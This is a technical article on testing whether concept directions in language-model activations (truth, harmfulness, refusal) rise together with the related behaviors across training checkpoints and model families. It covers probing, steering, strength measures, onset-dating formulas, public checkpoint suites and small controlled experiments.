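# Testing concept directions by co-variation: do internal representations and behavior rise together across training checkpoints and model families?

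## What a concept direction is, and how it can be tested without intervening

A concept direction is a line in a neural network's activation space along which inputs that involve a concept separate from inputs that don't. Researchers have found such directions in language models for truth, positive sentiment, refusal and several emotions. To test whether a direction affects a model's behavior, they usually alter it while the model runs and observe the output, but outsiders often lack the access to do this. A co-variation test requires less access. The researcher checks whether the direction appears or grows stronger at the same points in training, and in the same models, as the related behavior.

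### From text to activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each list then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Each block computes a new list and adds it to the token's running total, called the residual stream. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define the residual stream at a given token and layer as the token's starting list plus the outputs of every block up to that point.

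Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. They change with every input, unlike the weights, which are set during training. Sadeghi and Becker represent each text by the residual-stream vector at its last token, where attention can have brought in information from earlier tokens. In the models they studied, which have roughly 8 to 12 billion parameters, this vector holds several thousand numbers, so each text becomes a point in a space of several thousand dimensions.

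### Finding a direction and scoring an input

To illustrate the procedure, suppose a model represents each token with only two numbers, and a researcher runs three true and three false statements through it.

| Statement | Activation | Score on (1, 0) | Score on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True A | (3, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| True B | (5, 3) | 5 | 2 |
| True C | (7, 5) | 7 | 2 |
| False D | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |
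| False E | (2, 3) | 2 | −1 |
| False F | (4, 5) | 4 | −1 |

The true statements average (5, 3) and the false ones (2, 3). Subtracting gives the difference of class means, (3, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when scaled to length one. To score an input, the researcher projects it onto this direction by multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the products. A new statement at (6, 2) scores 6 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 6. The class means score 5 and 2, so the new statement is above their midpoint of 3.5, on the true side.

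Such scores are usually summarized by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table contains nine pairs of one true and one false statement, and the direction (1, 0) ranks eight of them correctly. In the remaining pair, True A scores 3 and False F scores 4, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

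A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labeled activations, and its weights also form a direction. For these six points, a probe could learn the direction (1, −1), which separates the classes completely. The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, but subtracting it from the first cancels the spread that the classes share. As *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains, the difference of means depends only on the two class centers, while a logistic-regression probe adjusts to every training example. For truthfulness and sentiment in three real models, Sadeghi and Becker got held-out AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 from a direction adjusted for within-class spread, and 0.60 to 0.89 from the plain difference of means.

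Principal component analysis is another option, which finds the direction of greatest spread without using labels. Applied to all six points, it gives roughly (0.83, 0.55), which mostly follows the variation within each class, and the AUROC drops to 0.67. She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, instead apply it to the differences between paired positive and negative inputs, which cancels much of what the two inputs share. The direction found for a concept therefore depends on the recipe, so a study that compares checkpoints has to use the same recipe for all of them.

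### Why a readable concept may go unused

Decodability is how well a simple linear readout, or probe, recovers a concept from activations. The researcher builds the probe from outside the model, so the model's later layers may not respond to the direction it finds. A probe can also score well by memorizing which words go with which label, as Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) note in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. They therefore subtract the score of a second probe, trained on randomly assigned labels, and call the remainder selectivity. Selectivity corrects for memorization but doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe found.

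An intervention addresses that question directly. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs. Ablation removes the activations' component along the direction. In the table, steering False E by two units along (1, 0) moves it from (2, 3) to (4, 3), while ablation instead moves it from (2, 3) to (0, 3). The researcher then compares the model's outputs with and without the change. Wang and colleagues describe an early version by Elazar and colleagues, who located a feature with a probe, removed its direction and measured how much the model's performance dropped.

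Experiments of this kind show that the direction that best reads a concept can have much less effect on the model's output than another direction. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the direction that best read truthfulness shifted the models' margin between true and false answers only 21 to 64% as much as the difference of means did. They compared the two at pushes that disturbed unrelated text equally, because a hard enough push along any direction changes something. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that probes confined to directions with large downstream effects steered much better than ordinary probes, yet their median accuracy was only slightly lower, at 90.4% rather than 93.8%. Ordinary probes were evidently using directions that barely affect the output, which added little to their accuracy.

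If steering along an estimated direction fails at some checkpoint, that is weak evidence that the model lacks the behavior at that point. She et al. tried to steer successive checkpoints of the Crystal model toward anger and saw no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, even though the model could express anger before then.

### When reading is the only option

Three situations rule out interventions. A researcher may have only logged activations from past conversations and no way to rerun those conversations. A company may host a model behind an interface that returns text, and perhaps activations or probe scores by agreement, but doesn't allow changes to the computation. A developer may share only measurements taken on its checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at successive points in training, and not the checkpoints themselves.

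A co-variation test requires measuring both the strength of the direction and the rate of the behavior across the same set of models or checkpoints. Logs from one finished model can usefully show that the direction is active on the inputs where the behavior occurs, but not whether strength and rate change together across models or checkpoints.

The design resembles a quasi-experiment, which in social science is a study that compares outcomes under different conditions without assigning those conditions at random. The term fits a little loosely, because the researcher assigns no conditions and relies on variation that model development produces anyway.

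Checkpoints from a single training run are the most accessible source of variation. They usually share an architecture and data source, which removes many of the differences found between separate models. But almost everything the model can do changes during training. A checkpoint is also a poor substitute for a model that completed a shorter training run. *EvoLM* (2025) found that snapshots taken after 20 and 40 billion tokens of a 160-billion-token run did consistently worse than models given complete training runs of 20 or 40 billion tokens.

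Repeated runs use the same recipe with a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights. If a behavior and the direction both appear early under some seeds and late under others, the number of training steps alone cannot explain the match, because the runs are compared at the same step. This is probably the cleanest of the three comparisons, but it fails when the runs barely differ, because there is too little variation to correlate.

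Comparing different models gives the widest variation in behavior but the least control. Some comparisons stay within a model family, a set of models from one developer that share architecture, data and training recipe and usually come in several sizes. In comparisons across families, many things differ at once. A direction from one model also cannot be applied directly to another, because the two have different coordinates and often different numbers of dimensions. The researcher can fit a new direction in each model from the same labeled texts, or learn a mapping between the two spaces. Sadeghi and Becker learned mappings between three families, and the transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the target model's above-chance AUROC.

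### What could explain a match

Take a model that starts refusing harmful requests during fine-tuning, at about the time a "harm" direction becomes strong. At least four accounts fit:

1. The behavior relies on the direction. Later layers read harm off that line, and refusal follows.
2. Both follow from a third thing. The fine-tuning data contain many harmful requests paired with refusals, and they teach the model to distinguish such requests and to refuse them by separate internal routes.
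3. The behavior's development shapes the direction. Once the model refuses, its activations at the end of a prompt begin to carry the coming refusal. Harmful prompts are the ones it refuses, so a harm probe picks up refusal and its score rises.
4. Two trends coincide. Many measures climb during training, and any two of them will correlate over time.

Most users of a concept direction hope to establish the first account. Timing can give some evidence against the third, because refusal can hardly have created a direction that was already strong well before the first refusals. Timing is much less useful for distinguishing among the other three accounts.

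Even the order in which a direction and a behavior appear during training can mislead. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied the output matrix, the final set of weights that turns activations into scores for the next word. The researchers took an activation from an early checkpoint of the model Pythia-1B on the prompt "The keys to the cabinet". "Is" scored higher than "are" when they applied that checkpoint's own output matrix to the activation, but "are" scored higher when they applied the final checkpoint's matrix. They then trained small models that differed only in how fast the output matrix learned. When it learned faster, the outputs became consistent with the activations sooner, and the final training loss changed little. A lag between direction and behavior may therefore come from the output matrix and be weak evidence about whether the direction drives the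 behavior.

### Open checkpoint suites

Researchers probed models across training before the current suites existed. According to Wang and colleagues, Saphra and Lopez (2019) compared a language model's representations over time with those of a separately trained model that predicted linguistic tags. Chiang and colleagues (2020) and Liu and colleagues (2021) tracked how well linguistic concepts could be decoded at successive checkpoints and used this to infer when a model acquired each one. Wang and colleagues object that this method assumes a rising probe score reflects acquisition, and that nobody had independently validated that assumption.

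Public work of this kind now depends on a few organizations that release their intermediate checkpoints. Because anyone can download the weights, a researcher can run the read-only test first and then check the result by intervening.

Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2023, remains the most controlled suite. It has 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models, all trained on the same data in the same order, as *LensLapse* (2026) describes. The checkpoints were saved at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 further runs, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. This makes it well suited to comparisons across repeated runs, but its models have only 14 to 410 million parameters, according to EleutherAI's page on *PolyPythias*, and are too small for many of the behaviors that matter in deployed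 models. Training was also largely stable across seeds, so there is less variation between runs to study.

LLM360 began in 2023 with two 7-billion-parameter models, Amber and Crystal, and *LLM360* (2023) presented the project as an ongoing framework for fully open releases. Its current generation, *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, November 2026), has six models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters and 380 checkpoints from every stage of training. Four of the models share one 22-trillion-token corpus and recipe, and these include two pairs trained on identical batches. Comparing the models within such a pair holds the training text constant while size or architecture changes.

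The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the OLMo models, including one series with closely spaced checkpoints from the start of training. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used 37 checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2, one every 1,000 steps from step 0 to 36,000. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025), at 7 and 32 billion parameters, also includes checkpoints from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, when refusal and similar behaviors mostly form. It has fewer early checkpoints, with none between steps 0 and 1,000 of pretraining, according to He and colleagues. An update, Olmo 3.1, followed in December 2025. Ai2's news page for August to November 2026 lists new training software, Olmo-core 3, but no newer Olmo language model.

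Apertus comes from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) released final and intermediate checkpoints of models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on text in more than 1,800 languages. Version 1.5 appeared on July 24, 2026, and Public AI announced in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) that a technical report and intermediate checkpoints would follow within weeks. The update continues the training of version 1.0 and adds images and audio, so comparing the two versions mixes the effects of more training and new kinds of data.

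A study can combine several model suites, but with somewhat coarser sampling of checkpoints. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) combined OLMo, LLM360 and Pythia models and sampled a checkpoint roughly every 20 billion tokens to keep the families comparable. He et al. found that Pythia's output matrix reorganizes between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, or within about the first 3 billion tokens, so checkpoints spaced 20 billion tokens apart would miss the change.

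## Measuring the strength of a direction and dating the start of a behavior

Before comparing a direction's curve with a behavior's, the researcher has to choose how to measure the direction's strength, which layer to measure it at, how to score the behavior, and what counts as the start of a rise. These choices can change which curve appears to rise first.

### Measures of strength

AUROC depends only on how the scores rank, so it stays the same if all activations double in size between two checkpoints. It reaches its maximum of 1 once every positive example scores above every negative one, and it stays there however much further the classes move apart.

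Separation in units of spread has no such ceiling. It is the distance between the two class means along the direction, divided by the standard deviation within a class. In the earlier table of true and false statements, the means along (1, 0) are 5 and 2 and each class has a standard deviation of 2, so the separation d is 1.5. If both classes follow bell curves of equal width, AUROC equals Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Separations of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 then give AUROCs of 0.50, 0.76, 0.92, 0.98 and 0.998. If a direction strengthens steadily, most of the rise in AUROC therefore comes near the start.

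A third option is the length of the vector between the class means, which is 3 in that table. This length doubles whenever all activations double, even though the classes overlap as much as before, so changes in it during training are hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports the spread of the activations.

None of these measures shows what the direction detects. Selectivity, which is a probe's score on the real labels minus the score of a probe trained on random labels, partly addresses this. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced it for part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word one of 45 grammatical tags. The control task gave each distinct word one random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred. A model cannot learn these tags from language training, so the control probe can succeed only by recognizing each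 word and memorizing its tag. A linear probe on ELMo, an older language model, scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points.

In the same experiments, Hewitt and Liang probed something close to an early checkpoint, a network with untrained weights that received ELMo's trained word vectors as input. The linear probe's accuracy was 96.3% on this network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone would suggest that training the weights added almost nothing. But selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer.

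A control task accounts only for the shortcut it imitates. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would succeed when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. Against the second control, average selectivity was 0.284 AUROC points for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. That seems too strong unless the control covers the likely shortcuts in the data.

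### Refitting the direction or keeping it fixed

A researcher can fit a new direction at every checkpoint, as Wang and colleagues did, or fit one direction and apply it to all of them. Refitting tests whether the concept is readable along some direction at each checkpoint, while a fixed direction tests only whether it is readable along that one.

Suppose true and false statements separate perfectly along (1, 0) at an early checkpoint and along (0, 1) at the last one. A direction refitted at each checkpoint scores 1 at both. The last checkpoint's direction, applied to the early checkpoint, may score no better than chance, although truth was just as readable then. A low score from a fixed direction can therefore mean that the concept was absent or that it had a different direction. Refitting avoids this problem, but each new fit may rely on a shortcut instead of the concept, and the scores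 can stay flat while the direction rotates.

Cosine similarity measures how far a direction has turned. It is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) refitted the refusal direction at successive checkpoints while fine-tuning three language models for ten passes through the data. The new directions drifted steadily away from the original, and the largest change came early, for example after a single pass. The original direction's score could have dropped because of this drift, even if refusal was still readable.

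A fixed direction suits some questions better. If a company has trained a monitor on its final model, applying the final direction to earlier checkpoints shows when that monitor would have started to work. Refitting is better for testing a claim that the concept became readable at some point. Reporting both, along with the cosine similarity, takes little extra work once someone has stored the activations.

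### Choosing a layer

Reporting the score of the best-scoring layer inflates the result, because a layer can score best partly by chance. If 32 layers were equally good and their scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best score would be about 0.04 too high on average. Neighboring layers have similar errors, so the real inflation is usually smaller. The researcher can remove this inflation by choosing the layer on one set of examples and reporting its score on a separate set.

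If the researcher picks the best layer separately at each checkpoint, the curve can mix several layers, and a bend may only reflect a switch between them. Choosing one layer based on the final model and using it at every checkpoint avoids this problem, but the concept will look weaker in earlier checkpoints that represented it in a different layer.

The choice of measure also affects which layer scores higher. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity than the first (31.4 versus 26.0).

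Averaging over layers can produce a date when little happened. Wang and colleagues measured how well a word's overall frequency could be decoded from Pythia-1B. Of the 14 layers they could date, decodability rose fastest between steps 32 and 64 in five, and between steps 512 and 1,000 in eight. The weighted average date fell between these two periods. Any single date should therefore come with a plot of the individual layers, which would show this.

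### Harmfulness directions in Olmo 3 7B

An exploratory study of harmfulness in Ai2's Olmo 3 7B shows how much these choices matter on a real training run. The researchers used 39 checkpoints: 28 from the main stage of pretraining, seven from two later pretraining stages, the finished base model and three successive fine-tuned versions. They took harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a public dataset sorted by type of harm, and kept seven categories: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. Each category had 1,000 training prompts and about 150 test prompts, with an equal number of harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset. At every checkpoint, they refitted a difference-of-means direction for each category, using the same layer, 15, each time because it had the highest AUROC in the final model.

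AUROC was already about 0.9 at checkpoints close to random initialization, before the model could have learned anything about harm. The suspected reason was that the directions were detecting a few telltale words, which even an untrained network passes along. As a check, a language model reworded the test prompts with different vocabulary and the same meaning. Early AUROC then fell to about 0.6 to 0.8 in some categories. For violence and privacy it stayed near its maximum even at initialization, so rewording had evidently not removed every cue.

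Further tests suggested that sentence form was another cue. When the harmless versions of the prompts kept the structure of the harmful ones and differed only in content, AUROC began near chance and mostly rose with training, as one would expect of a learned concept. AUROC was again high early in training when the harmless versions also differed in phrasing and syntax.

Random labels would not have exposed the problem. Across 20 runs with randomly swapped training labels, the average AUROC was 0.51, so subtracting the chance-level part would have left nearly all of the early signal. Swapping the labels broke the link between telltale words and harm, so the control direction could not be based on those words, as the real direction was.

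The curves for all seven categories were nearly identical on the original test prompts, so if the model had begun to refuse privacy violations at some checkpoint, the drug abuse curve would have matched that change about as well as the privacy curve. The vector lengths also moved together, with a large disruption early on and small changes later. The spread within every class, including the harmless one, shrank by several orders of magnitude. Separation measured in units of spread can therefore grow for all the categories at once without any change specific to one of them. A truthfulness direction, included for comparison, started lower and rose during pretraining, so the high early scores are not universal. The researchers thought the difference probably came from the datasets.

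On the same type of test prompts, harmfulness appears at step 0 with refitted directions, but fixed directions from the fine-tuned models begin to work only at about step 80,000 when applied to earlier checkpoints. Fixed directions from about step 80,000 onward also worked well on both later pretraining checkpoints and the fine-tuned models. Those from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked throughout pretraining but got worse on the fine-tuned models.

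The researchers also added directions from six checkpoints to the final model's activations, and the results fit the later date somewhat better. The earliest directions either made the model's output incoherent or failed to control refusal reliably. Directions from about step 100,000 onward modestly shifted the refusal rate the expected way, and those from fine-tuned checkpoints had larger effects. Because the experiment tests whether an old direction works in the final model, an early direction that failed this test could still have mattered at its own checkpoint.

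### Two formulas for onset

Wang and colleagues date a rise by its steepest part. For a score M at saved steps t₁, t₂ and so on, they compute this quantity for each pair of neighboring checkpoints:

[M(tᵢ₊₁) − M(tᵢ)] / [log tᵢ₊₁ − log tᵢ]

The onset is √(tᵢ × tᵢ₊₁) for the pair with the largest value, which is the midpoint of that interval on a logarithmic scale.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, who studied grammar and syntax-related attention patterns in BERT models, instead look for the point where a rise accelerates most:

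argmax over t of [f(t + d) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − d)]

Here f is the score and d is a fixed number of steps. The first bracket is the gain just after step t, and the second is the gain just before it.

The table applies both formulas to invented scores, with d set to 1,000 steps. "Slope" is the rise since the previous checkpoint per doubling of the step count, and "acceleration" is the value of the second formula.

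| Step | Direction AUROC | Slope | Acceleration | Refusal rate | Slope | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.50 | – | – | 0.02 | – | – |
| 2,000 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 0.52 | 0.02 | **0.07** | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 4,000 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | **0.55** |
| 5,000 | 0.70 | 0.31 | −0.01 | 0.60 | **1.74** | −0.48 |
| 6,000 | 0.79 | **0.34** | −0.05 | 0.68 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
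| 7,000 | 0.83 | 0.18 | −0.03 | 0.70 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| 8,000 | 0.84 | 0.05 | – | 0.70 | 0.00 | – |

By acceleration, the direction starts at step 3,000 and refusal at step 4,000, so the direction comes first. By steepest slope, the direction starts at step √(5,000 × 6,000), or about 5,480, and refusal at step √(4,000 × 5,000), or about 4,470, so refusal comes first. The direction strengthens gradually from an early start, while refusal starts later and jumps. Acceleration finds the beginning of a rise and steepest slope finds its fastest part, so the two rules give opposite orders whenever a slow rise starts before a fast one but reaches its steepest point after it.

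Using the logarithm of the step count also changes which interval has the steepest rise. In raw steps, the direction's largest gain is 0.10, between steps 4,000 and 5,000. The next gain is only 0.09, but it covers a smaller fraction of a doubling, so it is the largest gain per doubling.

Errors in the scores affect some formulas more than others. If each score has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the difference between neighboring scores has an error of about 1.4σ, and the acceleration has an error of about 2.4σ. When checkpoints are evenly spaced, dividing by the logarithm also magnifies late errors, by a factor of about five between steps 7,000 and 8,000 in the table. Wang and colleagues mostly avoid this magnification by using checkpoints whose step counts roughly double each time.

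A threshold is simpler, but it can also fail. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, first dated a capability to the point where its score reached half of the run's maximum. This rule failed when one extreme value late in a Pythia run raised the maximum, and the threshold with it. Howe switched to fixed thresholds and, in newly trained models, required the score to stay above the threshold for two evaluations in a row.

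Fixing the rule in advance prevents a researcher from choosing whichever one gives the expected order. Showing the result under other rules is still useful because the order can change. In Pythia-410M, Wang and colleagues' gradient-based signal came before decodability for 11 of 12 concepts under one definition, but for only four under another.

### The order that checkpoints can resolve

If someone had saved only steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 in the table, both curves would rise fastest between steps 4,000 and 8,000, and the first formula would date both to about step 5,660. The behavior's jump and the direction's slower climb would appear simultaneous. Wang and colleagues therefore treat two events as coinciding when they are less than half a checkpoint interval apart. When step counts double from one checkpoint to the next, this means the later date is less than √2 (about 1.41) times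 the earlier one.

To show that a direction precedes a behavior, a study needs at least one saved checkpoint where the direction is present and the behavior is not. In public Pythia models, Howe tracked the ability to continue a repeated sequence and two types of attention head that support it. Previous-token heads look back one token, and induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed. At 1.07 billion training tokens, the previous-token score had already risen, while the induction score and the ability itself were near zero. By the next checkpoint, at 2.1 billion tokens, the induction score and the ability had both jumped. Previous-token heads therefore came first, but no checkpoint separates the rise of induction heads from that of the ability, so their order is unknown.

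All five Pythia suites in that analysis jumped at the same checkpoint, so public checkpoints could not show whether an earlier precursor predicts an earlier ability. Howe then trained 30 small models that differed only in random seed and found that the ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The latest onset was only 1.31 times the earliest, so all 30 can fall between two consecutive checkpoints if the step count doubles from one to the next.

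Filling in values for missing checkpoints doesn't recover the order of changes. Chen and colleagues infer missing values from neighboring checkpoints to calculate acceleration. If a researcher fills a wide gap with a straight line, acceleration inside the gap is zero, so the formula places the break at or near a saved checkpoint. Chen and colleagues also examined MultiBERTs, a public set of repeated BERT runs, and found its checkpoints too far apart to time the sudden change in attention.

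### When the scoring rule creates the jump

Earlier work had reported "emergent abilities", which seemed absent in small models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these sudden gains came from how researchers scored answers. An exact-match test, for example, gives credit only if every token is correct. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets an L-token answer right with probability p^L. For five tokens, raising p from 0.6 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1 gives exact-match scores of 0.08, 0.17, 0.33, 0.59 and 1.00. Almost half of the total gain in exact matches comes in the last step, even though p rises by the same amount each time.

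They tested this on arithmetic with GPT-3 models. When they counted wrong tokens instead of exact matches, the apparent jumps became smooth. Small test sets had also hidden low but nonzero accuracy, since a model that is right once in 1,000 attempts will usually score zero on 100 questions. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. For one model family, several of these jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

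Their argument concerned models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to checkpoints and can mislead co-variation tests. Suppose a direction's separation grows steadily from 0 to 4 over five checkpoints while p grows steadily from 0.6 to 1.0. AUROC rises most in the first interval, and exact match rises most in the last. A study using these two measures would report that the direction came first, even though neither underlying quantity jumped or led the other.

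Later studies found jumps that remain when performance is measured with continuous scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined training checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval, two multiple-choice exams. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score all began to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a certain level. Chen and colleagues replaced accuracy on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences with the relative probability of the correct one, which also rose suddenly. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) reports similar results for most of the grammatical phenomena it covers, with the difference in log-probability rising over the same part of training as accuracy.

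Some of the clearest jumps appear on individual prompts. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tracked the probability of a single correct token in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds per size. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence, the probability stayed very low and then jumped between neighboring checkpoints. The jump came at different steps for different seeds, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. All-or-nothing scores can create false jumps, but this curve used no exact-match rule or threshold. Averaging over many prompts or seeds would have smoothed the curve and could have hidden the jump.

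Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a similar pattern in final results across seeds. They randomly reset the last attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B with 80 different seeds and continued training on text that was 10% MMLU questions. The models fell into two groups, one near 0% accuracy and one at or above 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing among four options. The groups remained distinct under a continuous loss measure (p < 0.001). But the lower group had failed to learn the answer format, so a jump on such a test may show when a model learned to give a valid answer rather than when it acquired the knowledge.

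Some behaviors may have no single onset. Baherwani and colleagues assumed that a model keeps a capability once it has it, and confirmed this for their tasks. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes models that switch back and forth between ways of generalizing during pretraining. The switching persists when the score is the difference between the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers, while performance on ten common datasets stays stable. Both onset formulas still return a date for such behavior, but that date marks only one of several switches. Comparing the full curves makes better use of the data and can show whether the direction weakens when the behavior disappears.

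## Experiments on small models where the concept is known in advance

With natural text, researchers don't know in advance when a model should acquire a concept or which of its outputs depend on it, so they have no expected order to compare with the observed one. Some researchers therefore generate the training data themselves. They choose the concept, decide which predictions it improves, and track both the representation and the behavior through training. In these experiments, the representation usually appears either together with the behavior that uses it or well before. The lag depends on which behavior researchers measure, the phase of training, and how easily a probe can succeed without relying on what the model has learned.

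### A truth direction and two behaviors

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained small transformers on invented facts. Each training example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. Every subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ both attributes in an example are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model can therefore use the first pair to predict whether the second attribute will be correct.

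The design imitates real text, where false statements tend to appear near each other. In a set of news articles that annotators had labeled for factuality, two events from the same article were both false in 0.09% of cases, about twice the 0.044% expected if errors were independent.

A model that has memorized the facts can predict the second attribute in two ways. If it ignores the first pair, its best option is to put a probability of about ρ on the memorized attribute and spread the rest over all the others. If it checks the first pair, it can be certain after a true pair and spread its probability evenly after a false one. When there are many possible attributes, checking lowers the average loss on that token by

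H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

This is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ρ. The saving is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5 but only about 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99, the value in the main experiments. A truth signal therefore helps the model little at ρ = 0.99, and it doesn't help at all until the model has memorized enough facts to detect an error.

Training followed that order in a one-layer model with 512 subjects and 512 attributes. The model memorized the facts within 1,000 batches and then gave the correct attribute on more than 99% of true sequences, but it was just as confident on false sequences, where it should have been unsure. A linear encoding of truth appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, and at about the same time the model began to lower its confidence after a false first pair.

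The truth direction therefore appeared together with the drop in confidence, long after the model could recall facts. A researcher who compared the direction with factual accuracy, which seems the natural choice, would have found that accuracy rose thousands of batches before the direction appeared. That would be good evidence that recall doesn't depend on the direction, but the researcher would miss the drop in confidence that accompanies it.

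The simultaneous onset in this model comes from a normalization step that rescales each activation vector to a fixed length. On activations taken before this step, a probe for truth did no better than always guessing the more common class. Ravfogel and colleagues explain why with a simplified model whose weights are easy to interpret. In it, the contributions of a subject and its correct attribute largely cancel, so the vector is shorter after a true pair than after a false one. Suppose the lengths are 1.41 and 1.73, and a coordinate marking the token's position equals 1 in both cases. Dividing by the length changes this coordinate to 0.71 for the true pair and 0.58 for the false one, so a threshold between these values separates true from false. The rescaling also raises the score of the memorized attribute after a true pair, which makes the prediction more confident.

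In the simplified model, the output weights do not use the position coordinate, so erasing it after normalization would leave every prediction unchanged. Yet this coordinate separates true from false perfectly, and it starts to do so when confidence starts to depend on truth. The direction that a probe finds therefore need not drive the behavior, even when theory fully explains why the two emerge at the same time.

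The models still memorized facts before they encoded truth when Ravfogel and colleagues changed the number of layers, the number of facts and the value of ρ. Raising ρ delayed the truth encoding. It still appeared at ρ = 0.999 but not at ρ = 1, where the training data contained no false sequences. Small transformers trained on real facts from the CounterFact dataset also memorized first and encoded truth later. In a one-layer version, probe accuracy rose early, dipped and rose again, so a rule for dating the onset could have selected either rise.

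### Behavior that arrives late or disappears first

An ability can also exist inside a model before ordinary prompts bring it out. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), Park, Okawa and colleagues trained diffusion models, a type of image generator, on images of large red, large blue and small red circles. They then prompted the models for small blue circles, which were not in the training data. They used a separate classifier to identify the color and size of the generated circles, and used the results to place each checkpoint in a "concept space" with one axis for color and one for size.

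The path through this space first headed toward one of the familiar combinations, then turned sharply toward small blue circles. At about 6,000 training steps, around the time of the turn, the researchers could get small blue circles in all five runs by adding or subtracting the internal components for a concept. Ordinary prompts began to work at about 8,000 steps in some runs and never worked in others. Exaggerating the color value in the prompt worked about as early as changing the internal components. Inserting the final model's prompt-processing module into earlier checkpoints also worked about as early, which suggests that the delay with ordinary prompts came mostly from how the model translated them into internal representations.

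Behavior can lag far behind ability. When Park and colleagues trained on photographs of faces, prompts for women with hats failed throughout 2 million steps, although interventions began to produce such images at around 500,000 steps. But the team measured the turn on finished images and found the hidden ability by intervening, so the experiment doesn't show that a probe would have detected the ability at the turn.

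During fine-tuning, a model can lose a behavior while still strongly representing the related concept. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, used an artificial grammar in which each hidden symbol has several interchangeable spellings. During pretraining, the model learned to generate correct sequences as its representation of the hidden symbols developed. They then fine-tuned it on text that used only half of the spellings. The model soon stopped producing the others, but for orders of magnitude more steps, its activations still represented them as equivalent to the spellings it had kept.

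In most of those fine-tuning checkpoints, the representation was still intact even though the behavior was gone. The model could still use the deleted spellings when they appeared in its input, and it began to lose this ability when the representation began to break down. As with the truth direction, the representation changed at the same time as the behavior that relied on it, but not at the same time as a closely related behavior.

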